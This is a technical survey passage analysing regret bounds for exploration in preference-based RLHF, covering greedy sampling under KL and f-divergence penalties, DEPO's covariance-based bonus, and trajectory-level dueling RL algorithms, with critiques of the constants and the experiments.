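Zhang and colleagues suggest how to approximate SI-CDB with a neural reward model. The learner starts each fit from the previous round's model and takes a few gradient steps, possibly on a sample of the old comparisons. It finds the challenger by alternating between improving the response and improving the optimistic reward function, with a penalty that keeps the function inside the confidence set. For large or continuous sets of responses, it can start several searches from different points. Their theorem covers only exact optimisation. Neither GINOP nor SI-CDB has a single differentiable loss like those of VPO and XPO, so applying either to a language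 model would require a separate reward model and a search over possible responses in every round.

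## Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty: greedy sampling

GINOP and SI-CDB search a confidence set in every round to decide what to compare. Greedy sampling instead fits a reward function to the labels so far and plays the policy that is optimal for it, without an exploration bonus. This can fail without a KL penalty, but with one, the learner's policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that the KL-regularised regret of greedy sampling grows only like log T.

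### Why regret is quadratic in the reward error

The KL-regularised objective is a linear function of the policy minus β times a strongly convex one. It is therefore strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards around a single peak, and a small step away from the peak lowers its value in proportion to the square of the step.

The exact loss is easy to derive for one prompt. Let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r⋆(y) be the error in the estimated reward, and let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward function r⋆ + sΔ. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s moves from the optimal policy π⋆_β to the learner's policy π_1. The regret of the round is β · KL(π_1 ‖ π⋆_β), and inserting the closed forms of the two policies gives

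regret = E_{π_1}[Δ] − β log(Z_1/Z_0),

where Z_s is the number that makes the probabilities of π_s add up to one. The derivative of β log Z_s with respect to s is E_{π_s}[Δ], and the second derivative is Var_{π_s}(Δ)/β. Integration by parts then yields

regret = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_{π_s}(Δ) ds.

The variance is quadratic in the error and does not change when a constant is added to all rewards. Wu and colleagues use a slightly weaker bound, in which the regret is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under one of the policies π_s.

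For the three responses from earlier, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, overestimating the best response's lead by 0.1 adds 0.00095 to the regret each round. Overestimating it by 0.2 adds 0.0037, almost four times as much.

The squared error after t informative comparisons is typically of order 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error itself, which is of order 1/√t and adds up to order √T.

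If every estimated reward gap is within e of its true value, the regret of a round is at most e and also at most e²/(8β). The quadratic bound is the smaller of the two only when e is below 8β, which is 0.16 at β = 0.02. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* finds the same transition for A responses with numerical rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound grows like √(AT) until round A/β² and is of order A/β afterwards, and a lower bound of order (A/β) · log T nearly matches it. With ten responses and β = 0.02, the transition comes after about 25,000 rounds.

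### How greedy sampling explores

In each round of the algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse, the first response comes from the policy fitted to the current estimate and the second from the reference policy. The rewards lie in [0, 1], and the class contains N reward functions, including the true one. With d for the eluder dimension of reward differences, the proof bounds the KL-regularised regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

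4e · (1/β) · e^(2/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

For linear rewards d itself contains a logarithm of T, so the bound grows like log²T.

The proof has to deal with a mismatch. The regret depends on the error under an intermediate policy π_s, but the learner only collects data under its own policy. Optimistic algorithms close such gaps by trying whatever might be good. Wu and colleagues instead use the fact that, for rewards in [0, 1], any policy that is optimal for some reward function satisfies

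e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The probabilities that two such policies assign to any response therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). The learner's policy gives each response at least e^(−2/β) times as often as π_s does, even if the learner badly underrates it. The expected squared error under π_s is thus at most e^(2/β) times the expected squared error on the pairs the learner compares, and the eluder dimension bounds the sum of the errors on those pairs.

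The constant includes the slope factor. The proof uses a lower bound of 1/(2e) on the slope of σ, which holds when rewards differ by at most 1. It multiplies the squared errors by 2e where it should use (2e)², but this changes only the constant. For a general range R, the slope bound would contribute κ² and the exponential would become e^(2R/β).

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the bounded ratio to remove the eluder dimension as well. That dimension guards against a learner whose data keep moving to new responses. Under a KL penalty, every past policy was within a factor of e^(2/β) of the policy that matters now, so a function that fits the past well cannot be far wrong on it. For numerical rewards, their bound is of order

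(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ),

and they extend the argument to comparisons, both with and without Bradley–Terry. They also compare greedy sampling with a bonus-based algorithm whose bound has d in place of e^(2/β). Greedy sampling has the better guarantee if the penalty is strong and the class is complex. At β = 0.2, for instance, d would have to exceed about 22,000, ignoring logarithms.

### The constant at realistic KL weights

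| KL weight β | e^(2/β) | Wu and colleagues' factor in front of d · log(NT/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 1/3 | 403 | 13,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 5.3 × 10^10 |
| 0.02 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 1.5 × 10^46 |

When rewards lie in [0, 1], a greedy learner can lose at most 2 per round. At the realistic value β = 0.02, the theorem's bound is useless because it is no smaller than this maximum loss, summed over rounds, for more than 10^45 rounds.

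Wu and colleagues state the theorem with exp(1/β) in the main text and derive exp(2/β) in the appendix. The smaller factor is in fact correct, because the second response comes from π_ref in every round. Whatever the first response is, the expected squared error on the compared pair is at least the variance of Δ under π_ref. The variance under π_s is at most ρ times that, where ρ is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for any reward function in the class can raise a response's reference probability. The regret of a round is then at most

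(ρ/(2β)) · (expected squared error on the compared pair).

ρ is never more than e^(1/β), but it also can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. If the reference policy gives every response at least 1% of the time, ρ is at most 100 even at β = 0.02. The exponential thus measures how poorly a reference policy may cover the good responses, and with a reasonable one the constant is far smaller.

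This also limits what small simulations can show. Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic algorithms on problems with six responses and five features for β = 1, and ran greedy sampling alone for β = 1/2 and 1/3. Greedy sampling converged about as fast as the optimistic algorithms, with slightly higher total regret. With a uniform reference policy over six responses, ρ is at most 6 for any β, so such a test would not show the exponential.

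### Penalties other than KL

Developers can replace the KL penalty with another f-divergence, which averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π_ref. The KL penalty is the case f(u) = u log u. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a logarithmic regret bound for a range of such penalties. The algorithm in this theorem is optimistic, not greedy. It adds a bonus to the estimated rewards and draws the second response from the previous policy, as Li and Yan's algorithm does.

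The regret is of order (1/β) · C · d · log(NT/δ), where C depends on f, and the bound has no general factor of e^(2/β). For KL, where C = 1, the derivation above shows why. If the learner overestimates every reward, Δ is never negative. Moving s towards 1 then shifts probability towards responses with large Δ, so the mean squared error is largest under π_1, the policy the learner plays. The proof therefore doesn't need to compare two policies, and no ratio between them enters the bound. Rewards again lie in [0, 1], so a slope factor remains in the constant, and the result does not contradict Li and Yan's conjecture that avoiding an exponential in R means a slower rate.

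The theorem requires that π_ref gives every response positive probability, that the derivative f' is invertible, and that f' is undefined at zero. The last condition prevents the optimal policy from giving any response zero probability, and it excludes total variation and the pure chi-squared divergence. The definition of C implies that it is the largest value of 1/(u · f''(u)) over the ratios u that optimal policies can reach.

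| Penalty | 1/(u · f''(u)) |
|---|---|
| KL | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| Forward KL | u |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + u |

Adding a chi-squared term to KL therefore improves the bound, though only slightly if an optimal policy makes some response very rare. Forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, can give a much worse bound. If π_ref gives the only good response with probability one in a million and β = 0.02, the optimal policy under forward KL gives it 98% of the time, so C is about 980,000.

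A second algorithm in the paper avoids computing a bonus. It concentrates its comparisons on responses whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. Its error falls like 1/T, but the guarantee is asymptotic and gives no bound on how large T must be before this rate holds. In simulations with ten responses, it did better than the bonus-based algorithm, and plain greedy sampling was competitive.

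### General preferences and feature diversity

Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the constant for greedy sampling is even larger. In Wu and colleagues' 2025 proof, it contains e^(9/β), which is about 10^195 at β = 0.02. Lee and colleagues avoid this exponential by making an assumption about the features.

In the generalised bilinear model, the probability that y beats y' is a fixed increasing function of φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y'), where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This model can represent cyclic preferences. A policy's regret is how far its KL-regularised value against its strongest opponent falls below ½.

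The argument needs only a strongly convex penalty and not the formula for the KL-optimal policy. Every estimate of Θ correctly predicts that a policy beats itself half the time. An error in Θ therefore matters only to the extent that the strongest opponent differs from the learner's policy, and strong convexity keeps the two close when the regret is small. Let X be the regret and E the size of the estimation error. Up to constants,

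X ≤ √(X/β) · E + E²,

and solving for X gives a bound of order (1 + 1/β) · E². Regret is again quadratic in the error.

To bound E, Lee and colleagues assume feature diversity. The learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction of the d-dimensional feature space, with an average squared component of at least C_min in each. Greedy sampling draws the first response from the fitted policy and the second from this exploration policy. With κ for the inverse of the smallest slope, the regret is at most of order

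κ · d⁴ · (log T)² / (β · C_min),

and also at most of order d² · √(κT/C_min) · log T, which takes over when β is very small.

For ten features, β = 0.02 and C_min = 0.1, the largest possible value, the first bound is 5 million · κ · (log T)². This is still large but, unlike 10^195, not effectively infinite. Lee and colleagues argue that developers can approximate an exploration policy by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. The learner still explores under this assumption, but it does so through a separate policy, and C_min measures how well that policy explores.

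### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses a weaker criterion, "temperature-zero regret". It evaluates only the response that the fitted reward function scores highest, rather than the whole randomised policy, and adds up how much worse this response is than the best one. It does not count regret from the pairs of responses that people compare during training. In Kang's version of greedy sampling, both responses in a pair come from the current policy.

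The expected total regret stays below a constant, however long training runs, under two conditions. The class of reward functions must be compact, which roughly means that for any given accuracy, finitely many of them approximate all the others. Also, on almost every prompt, every function in the class must rate its best response above all others by at least some fixed margin.

Under these conditions, every wrong rule for choosing a response has regret of at least some fixed positive amount, because the class contains only finitely many different rules. Two functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere agree on the best response, and finitely many functions approximate the whole class to that accuracy. The probability that the best fit still follows a wrong rule after t comparisons falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these probabilities is finite.

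The margin condition is very restrictive. It implies that nearby reward functions agree on the best response, so any two functions connected by a continuous path within the class must agree too. A class of linear functions with weights anywhere in a ball, or of neural networks with weights anywhere in a box, therefore satisfies the condition only if the best responses are already known. Kang shows that linear and neural classes with compact parameter sets can satisfy the compactness condition, but this doesn't imply that they satisfy the margin condition.

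The constant still depends exponentially on 1/β. For pairwise comparisons, the bound contains the factor e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. B is at least R/2, so for R = 1 and β = 0.02 the factor is at least e^200, or about 10^87.

Kang's simulation adapts the six-response problem from Wu and colleagues, with β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and 200 rounds. The top-ranked response was almost always correct well before round 100. After rejecting 46 other reward functions, Kang picked a true one with a gap of at least 0.27 between the two best responses on every prompt. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class violates the margin condition, because it includes a function that rates all responses equally. The theorem therefore can't explain the fast learning in this test, and the large reward gaps are an obvious candidate.

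### Do these results make exploration unnecessary?

Greedy sampling's logarithmic regret and the √T regret of the algorithms that explore refer to different losses, so the better rate doesn't show that a bonus is pointless. In the three-response example with β = 1, a learner that plays π⋆_β from the start has no KL-regularised regret. It still gives the candidate 27% of the time, so its reward regret is about 270,000 over a million rounds.

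A smaller β reduces this loss but delays the logarithmic rate. To keep the penalty's contribution to reward regret at order √T, β must shrink like 1/√T. The transition at round A/β² then falls after the end of the run, so the bound is again √(AT).

The second reason is the reference policy. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but a small example shows that greedy sampling can lose this much. In the example, two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability e^(−1/(2β)), which is about 1 in 72 billion at β = 0.02. The optimal policy almost always gives the better response and has a regularised value of about 0.5, while the reference policy's value is almost zero.

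Suppose the fitted rewards stay equal until some label distinguishes the two responses. Until then, the learner plays the reference policy, and nearly every pair contains the worse response twice. The better response takes about 36 billion rounds on average to appear, by which time the total regret is about 18 billion. With even smaller reference probabilities, the exponent of the regret can get arbitrarily close to 1/β, so the factor e^(1/β) is essentially tight for greedy sampling in the worst case. Xie and colleagues' example of online DPO failing with a small β works the same way.

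An optimistic learner would assume that the untested response has reward 1 and produce it in the first few rounds. About 40 direct comparisons would then be enough to tell the two responses apart, as with the best response and the candidate earlier.

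## A bonus computed from past comparisons: DEPO

An optimistic learner needs to identify the responses its labels have not tested. VPO, XPO and POPO do this only indirectly, through how far an estimated reward can rise before it fits the labels badly. With linear rewards, a learner can compute any pair's uncertainty directly from the covariance matrix of past comparisons. Data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), which Zhang and colleagues published in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in 2026, does this for language models and adds the result to POPO's exploration term.

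### Features from a frozen model

DEPO takes its features from hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes at each token before it predicts the next one. It averages the last layer's hidden states over a response and projects the average to d = 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The model that supplies the hidden states is frozen, so the feature map does not change during training.

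The recipe comes from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find varied answers to problems with checkable solutions. In the paper's tests, averaging over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using a single token near the end. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as the same model trained without it did with 256. This is good evidence that hidden states can distinguish new answers from repeated ones, but DEPO's theorem needs the stronger assumption that the reward is linear in these features.

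Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, had already added a bonus computed from past data to online DPO. Their algorithm, COPO, estimates how often a response has come up before by labeling each logged response with random coin flips and training a small network to predict them. If a response has come up m times, the best prediction is the average of m flips, whose square is 1/m on average, so a large output indicates a rare response. Their regret bound for linear rewards is of order d√T times a slope factor of about e^B, where B is the upper limit on the length of the weight vector.

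DEPO works with pairs. It joins the two feature vectors end to end into a vector ψ of 2d numbers and computes

V_t = λI + Σ ψ_s ψ_sᵀ and b_t = w_t · √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ),

where w_t is the confidence width and b_t is the elliptical bonus, here called the uncertainty radius. The exploration term is

α · E[σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) + b_t)],

with y from the policy π in training and y' from the comparison policy. Setting b_t to zero gives POPO's term.

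Joining the vectors, instead of subtracting one from the other, can give a large radius to a response paired with itself, even though that comparison provides no information. The experiments largely avoid this because Zhang and colleagues subtract the average feature vector of each prompt's sampled responses from each response's vector. If there are only two responses, the centred vectors are opposites, so ψ depends only on their difference.

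### The two regret bounds

Let N be the number of reward functions in the class and S a limit on the length of the weight vector for pairs. Since ψ has length at most 1, no reward gap exceeds S, which therefore plays the part of R. With α = √T, the preference regret is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ and up to logarithms, at most of order

√T · log(N/δ) + e^(O(S)) · d√T.

The theorem gives another bound for "γ-diverse" tasks. These are tasks in which, in every round and whatever happened before, the covariance of ψ is at least γ times the identity matrix. In other words, ψ has an average squared component of at least γ in every direction. The bound is then

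√T · log(N/δ) + e^(O(S)) · √d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²).

The part with log N comes from the likelihood, as in VPO's proof. The rest is half the sum of the uncertainty radii. As in the standard proof for linear rewards, the confidence width contributes a factor of e^(O(S)) · √d, and the lengths √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) add up to order √(dT). Under the diversity assumption, the lengths add up to order √(T/γ) + 1/γ² instead.

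The exponential factor is a drawback compared with POPO, whose proof stays in units of preference throughout, though POPO's theorem assumes linear probabilities instead of linear rewards. DEPO first converts the evidence into an error bar on the reward, which multiplies it by κ, and then puts the error bar back inside σ, which divides it by at most 4. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues use the smallest slope of σ among the comparisons made, but the proof in the appendix uses the smallest slope over the whole range.

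The general bound is large even for S = 1, where κ is about 5. Preference regret over T rounds can't exceed T, and with d = 512, ignoring constants and logarithms, κd√T falls below T only after almost 7 million rounds.

### Why diversity does not improve the bound

Zhang and colleagues present √(dT/γ) as an improvement on d√T. For this to be true, γ would have to exceed 1/d. Let C be the covariance of ψ in some round. Because ψ has length at most 1,

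trace(C) = E[‖ψ‖²] ≤ 1.

The trace is also the sum of the 2d eigenvalues of C, each of which is at least γ. Hence 2dγ ≤ 1, so γ is at most 1/(2d), and

√d · √(T/γ) ≥ √d · √(2dT) = √2 · d√T.

If ψ contained only the difference between the two feature vectors, there would be d eigenvalues, γ could be at most 1/d, and the bound would still be at least d√T. Diversity can reduce the sum of the radii by at most a factor of √(log T). That saving has to be weighed against the additive term, in which 1/γ² is at least 4d², or about a million for d = 512.

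Rescaling the features cannot help. Features that are √d times longer allow γ to be d times larger, but they also make every numerator in the radius √d times larger, and the two effects cancel. More generally, if C stays the same, V_t is about tC after t rounds, and the average squared length of a new ψ under V_t⁻¹ is

trace(C · (tC)⁻¹) = 2d/t.

This holds for any invertible C, however unevenly it covers the space, because the learner rarely has to predict in directions that its pairs rarely take.

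When both responses come from the current policy, as in the experiments, the diversity condition also has the same defect as the condition behind CoLSTIM's better rate. It keeps the reward gaps between paired responses from shrinking, so the preference regret must grow linearly in T.

### Conditions under which coverage helps

A real gain of √d is possible if the confidence width no longer contains its own factor of √d. Kim, Lee and Paik (2022), in *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove a regret bound with a leading term of order √(κT/φ) for bandits with a single choice per round. Here φ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, averaged over all available actions. The trace limit on γ also applies to φ, which equals 1/(d + 2) for features uniform on the unit ball. The leading term is then of order √(κdT) instead of d√T, because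 the width contains the logarithm of the number of actions in place of d. The bound assumes that the action sets are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

DEPO's theorem already assumes a finite class of rewards, so a width of order √(log N) might be possible there too. But that width would also lower the general bound to κ√(dT log N), and diversity would again give no improvement over that bound.

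Diversity matters more when the best response beats all others by a fixed margin. For linear rewards observed directly, Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that an optimistic learner's total regret then stays below a constant if the features of the best actions alone span the whole space. The learner keeps measuring every direction while it plays the best action, and it stops making mistakes once its error bars are smaller than the margin. *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts* (2020) has a similar result, with a constant that falls as diversity rises.

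This doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, since a learner that compares the best response with itself learns nothing from the comparison. A fixed margin also seems implausible for language models, because slightly rewording the best response should hardly change its reward.

DEPO's regret bound would adapt to the data if it kept the determinant of V_T. The last step of the proof replaces this determinant with its largest possible value. Without that step, the bound would be of order κ · log(det V_T/det λI) · √T. *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit* (2026) divides a similar log-determinant by about log T to define an "effective dimension", which replaces d in its regret bounds. The effective dimension is small when the features concentrate in a few directions, so these bounds are tighter when the features are less diverse.

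### The update in practice

The theoretical radius would be too large to be useful at the scale of the experiments. Suppose S = 1, λ = 1, δ = 1% and there are 60,000 past comparisons, with ψ of length 1 and spread evenly over its 1,024 directions. If the comparisons include gaps close to 1, the radius in the main text is at least 43 for a typical pair, although no reward gap can exceed 1. An offset of 43 inside σ makes almost every win probability practically 1, so the term would be practically the same for almost every pair.

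Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the width with 0.02 divided by the median length √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) among past pairs. A pair of median novelty always gets an offset of about 0.02, and a pair twice as novel gets about 0.04. The theoretical radius shrinks as data accumulate, but this offset depends only on how novel a pair is relative to past pairs.

The implemented term also averages over logged pairs instead of fresh responses from the policy being trained. This removes the main way the bonus could cause exploration. In the theoretical term, the policy can increase the bonus by producing uncertain responses more often. For a logged pair, the policy cannot influence the offset, which affects the gradient only through the factor σ'(u + b_t), where u is the part that depends on the policy. An offset of b changes the slope of σ by a factor of at most e^b. For the median pair, this is a change of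 at most 2%, and only 0.01% at u = 0.

DEPO's formula also differs from POPO's in the sign of the comparison response's log-ratio. The simplified term that Chen and colleagues implemented for POPO has a minus sign, so training lowers that response's probability, while the formula in the DEPO paper has a plus sign, so training raises it. When u is positive, a larger offset means a smaller slope. With a minus sign, training therefore lowers the probability of uncertain responses slightly less than that of familiar ones, which fits the DEPO paper's aim of not giving up on them too early. With a plus sign, it raises their probability slightly less. The plus sign may be a misprint, but the theorem covers neither version.

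Even the theoretical update differs from the one in the proof. The proof puts a fixed maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap inside σ, whereas the update uses the log-ratios of the policy it is optimising. Zhang and colleagues treat the estimate and the log-ratios as equal, but a policy trained with an optimistic term is generally not the maximum-likelihood one.

### Experiments

The main experiment repeats the set-up of Chen and colleagues, and the table shows results after the third iteration.

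| Measure | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.36 ± 0.13 | −2.11 ± 0.34 | −2.02 ± 0.16 | −1.94 ± 0.28 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts (%) | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
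| MT-Bench | 8.29 ± 0.34 | 8.21 ± 0.41 | 8.38 ± 0.38 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 78.4 ± 0.5 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 78.4 ± 0.4 |

DEPO leads or ties in every row, but its lead over POPO is small. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what the spreads measure or how many runs they come from. If the spreads are standard deviations across runs, DEPO's lead over POPO is about 1.2 times the two algorithms' combined spread on held-out win rate and about 1.5 times on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

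DEPO leads POPO by 0.06 in average reward on AlpacaEval prompts, but the noise seems to be at least as large as that lead. DEPO's average reward is 0.66 in one of the paper's tables and 0.21 in another, for what should be the same default configuration.

For the first two iterations, all 24 of the baselines' win rates and average rewards on held-out and AlpacaEval prompts match the earlier table by Chen and colleagues to the printed precision. Fresh runs are unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures probably come from the earlier paper, which gave no spreads.

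The exploration weight α matters more than the choice of algorithm. DEPO's held-out win rate drops to 72.4% at twice the default α and to 72.2% at a tenth of the default, both slightly below plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues also tried offset scales from 0.01 to 0.1 and found that 0.02 worked best. They did not report a run with the offset set to zero, which would have isolated the effect of the past comparisons.

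DEPO's lead is larger in code generation. Here Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote pairs of programs for problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the program that passed more test cases won.

| Problems solved at the first attempt | Starting model | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56.1% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Medium | 3.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
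| Hard | 6.9% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.7% |

These results are reported without any measure of spread. The starting model solved a larger share of the hard problems than of the medium ones, so the test set may be small or unusual. If a split had 100 problems, for example, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than DEPO's lead.

None of the experiments measures regret directly. The closest measure is the win rate, because the gap between two algorithms' win rates against a fixed opponent equals the gap in their preference regret per round against it. On held-out prompts, DEPO's win rate was 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than POPO's in the three iterations. These differences don't show how far either algorithm is from the best possible policy. Like the 2024 tests, they also don't show how regret grows with T. No experiment varied the reward range or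 the number of features.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how widely the collected pairs cover the feature space. The ten largest eigenvalues of the covariance account for 59% of the total under DEPO, 62% under XPO and POPO, and 69% under DPO. The reported effective dimension is 81% of d for DEPO and 73% for DPO. It is defined here as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. These values are incompatible with the eigenvalue shares, because if ten eigenvalues make up 59% of the total, the effective dimension is at most 29, which is under 6% of d = 512.

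Even if the eigenvalue shares are correct and DEPO's pairs do cover more directions, its regret bound would not necessarily be smaller. With 60,000 comparisons, λ = 1 and ψ of length 1, the shares of the top ten and top fifty eigenvalues imply that the log-determinant version of the effective dimension is at most about 284 for DEPO and 247 for DPO, which has no bonus.

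## Comparing whole trajectories in an unknown environment

DEPO and most of the algorithms before it treat a response as a single choice. A robot takes many actions in a row, and its surroundings may react in ways that are partly random and initially unknown. Theorists model such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each of the H steps in an episode, the learner sees a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to state s' with transition probability P(s'|s, a). In each of T episodes, the learner runs two policies, and a person says which of the two trajectories (the full sequences of states and actions) they prefer.

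XPO's token-level analysis also covers multiple steps, but there the action determines the next state. When transitions are random, the learner has to estimate both the rewards and the transition probabilities P, and it needs a confidence set for each.

### A reward range that grows with the number of steps

If every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H, so the reward range R is H. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) accordingly gives the slope factor as κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20.

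Long tasks don't always have a large κ, though. If people prefer the best trajectory to the worst one 99% of the time, R is 4.6 and κ is about 100, regardless of the number of steps. κ grows exponentially only if preferences become more one-sided as trajectories get longer. Dividing all rewards by H does not help in that case, because the Bradley–Terry model would then predict that the best trajectory beats the worst at most 73% of the time.

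GINOP and SI-CDB keep κ out of the leading term because the reward gap of a pair is never larger than its regret, which fails when transitions are random. If the best policy earns 10 in half of its runs and 0 in the other half, a learner that runs it twice has no regret, but in half of the episodes the two trajectories differ by 10 and the label gives almost no information. The proofs for those two algorithms therefore do not carry over directly, and none of the trajectory bounds below confines κ to an additive term.

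### Linear scores for trajectories

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) assume that a trajectory's total reward is linear in d known features of the whole trajectory, so it need not be a sum over steps. For example, a robot could earn its reward only if it visits every room exactly once, and its best action would then depend on where it has already been.

Their algorithm, LPbRL, applies MaxInP's rule to policies. Among the policies that might still be optimal, it runs the two whose expected features differ most in poorly covered directions. The labels depend on the trajectories that occurred, while regret depends on the average over all the trajectories a policy might produce. The proof therefore uses one covariance matrix for the observed trajectories and another for the averages, and shows that the second is at most about twice the first plus a logarithmic term.

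If the learner knows the transitions, the average regret is of order κd√T, as in the single-step linear proof. (A remark after the theorem has √κ, but it leaves out the part of the confidence width that comes from label noise.) If the transitions are unknown and there are finitely many states and actions, LPbRL counts how often it has tried each action in each state. The uncertainty about an action's effects shrinks like one over the square root of that count, and the algorithm adds up this uncertainty along each policy's expected path. With |S| states and |A| actions, the regret is of order

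κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^(3/2)|S|√(|A|dT),

up to logarithms. The abstract leaves out κ. Pacchiano and colleagues also compute κ from the largest score of a single trajectory, although the difference between two scores can be twice as large.

The first term is the regret from learning from labels, and the other two are the regret from learning the environment. The table compares the three terms for 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features and a million episodes, with R = H and ignoring constants and logarithms.

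| Steps H | Label term | Environment terms | Largest possible average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 million | 8.7 million | 5 million |
| 10 | 220 million | 26 million | 10 million |
| 20 | 4.9 trillion | 82 million | 20 million |

The bound is uninformative in all three cases. The unknown environment contributes most to the bound with 5 steps, but with 20 steps the labels contribute almost 60,000 times as much as the environment.

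### General preferences between trajectories

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) drop the linear score and do not assume that rewards exist. They assume only that the preference function and the transitions belong to known classes, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Regret is how much this policy's win probability against each of the two policies played exceeds ½.

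Their algorithm, PbOP, fits the preference function to the labels by least squares. Fitting the transitions is harder because the usual methods check a transition model by how well it predicts future reward, and the learner observes no reward here. For each state and action, PbOP instead finds the function of the next state whose expected value varies most across the plausible transition models, and fits the model to the observed values of that function. Each new observation then tests the model where it is most uncertain. As in LPbRL, the learner runs the most uncertain pair of policies among those that might still be optimal.

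With d_pref and d_env for the eluder dimensions of the two classes, and N_pref and N_env for the numbers of functions needed to approximate them, the regret is of order

√(d_pref · T · log N_pref) + √(d_env · H · T · log N_env).

When preference probabilities and transitions are both linear in known features, this bound matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the second term.

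κ does not appear in the formula, and regret is in win probability, so PbOP might seem to avoid the exponential. But for a logistic function of d features, the paper's own bound on d_pref is of order d times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slope. That ratio is κ/4, which brings the first term back to order κd√T. The same thing can happen to SE-POPO's coefficient d_PGEC when rewards are linear.

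### Random noise instead of a search over policies

LPbRL and PbOP search over pairs of policies, which is infeasible even for small problems. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10^60 ways to assign an action to each state at a single step. Planners normally avoid such a search by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and needs a separate reward for each step. The uncertainty about a pair of trajectories does not split into separate terms for each step.

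Wu and Sun solve this problem with random noise. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, estimates the reward weights from the labels and then adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in the directions that past comparisons have covered poorly. The noisy estimate still assigns a reward to each step, so dynamic programming can find its best policy. To handle the unknown transitions, the algorithm also adds noise to its estimates of future value. With constant probability the noise makes the estimates optimistic, which is enough for the proof. The second trajectory in each comparison comes from the previous episode's policy. Li and Yan made the same choice for single responses two years later.

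PR-LSVI was the first algorithm for this setting to combine sublinear worst-case regret with a running time polynomial in the size of the problem. It assumes that both rewards and transitions are linear in d features of the state and action. If the learner asks for a label in practically every episode, the two-response regret is of order

d³H^(5/2) · √(κT) + d^(17/2)H^(11/2) · κ^(3/2),

when κ is large compared with the squared length of the weight vector. For the logistic function, √κ in the leading term is plausible because labels have the least noise where the slope is smallest. The theorem also covers other link functions, including a straight line with slope 1/κ, and there the factor would have to be κ. In practice the additive term is the larger problem. For d = 10 and H = 10, it exceeds the largest possible regret for more than 10^19 episodes.

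The algorithm can also save labels. It draws pairs of reward functions from the noisy distribution and asks the person to compare the two trajectories only if the functions in a pair disagree about them, on average, by more than a threshold. With a threshold of T^(−b), for b up to ½, regret grows like T^(1−b) and the number of labels like T^(2b). Up to factors that don't depend on T, no algorithm can achieve that regret with fewer labels. Counting only powers of T, a million episodes with b = ¼ would need 1,000 labels and have a regret of about 32,000, compared with a million labels and a regret of 1,000 for b = ½. But the bound on the number of labels also has a factor of d⁴κ², so in the example with 10 features and 10 steps, it guarantees no saving at b = ¼ until T exceeds 10^25.

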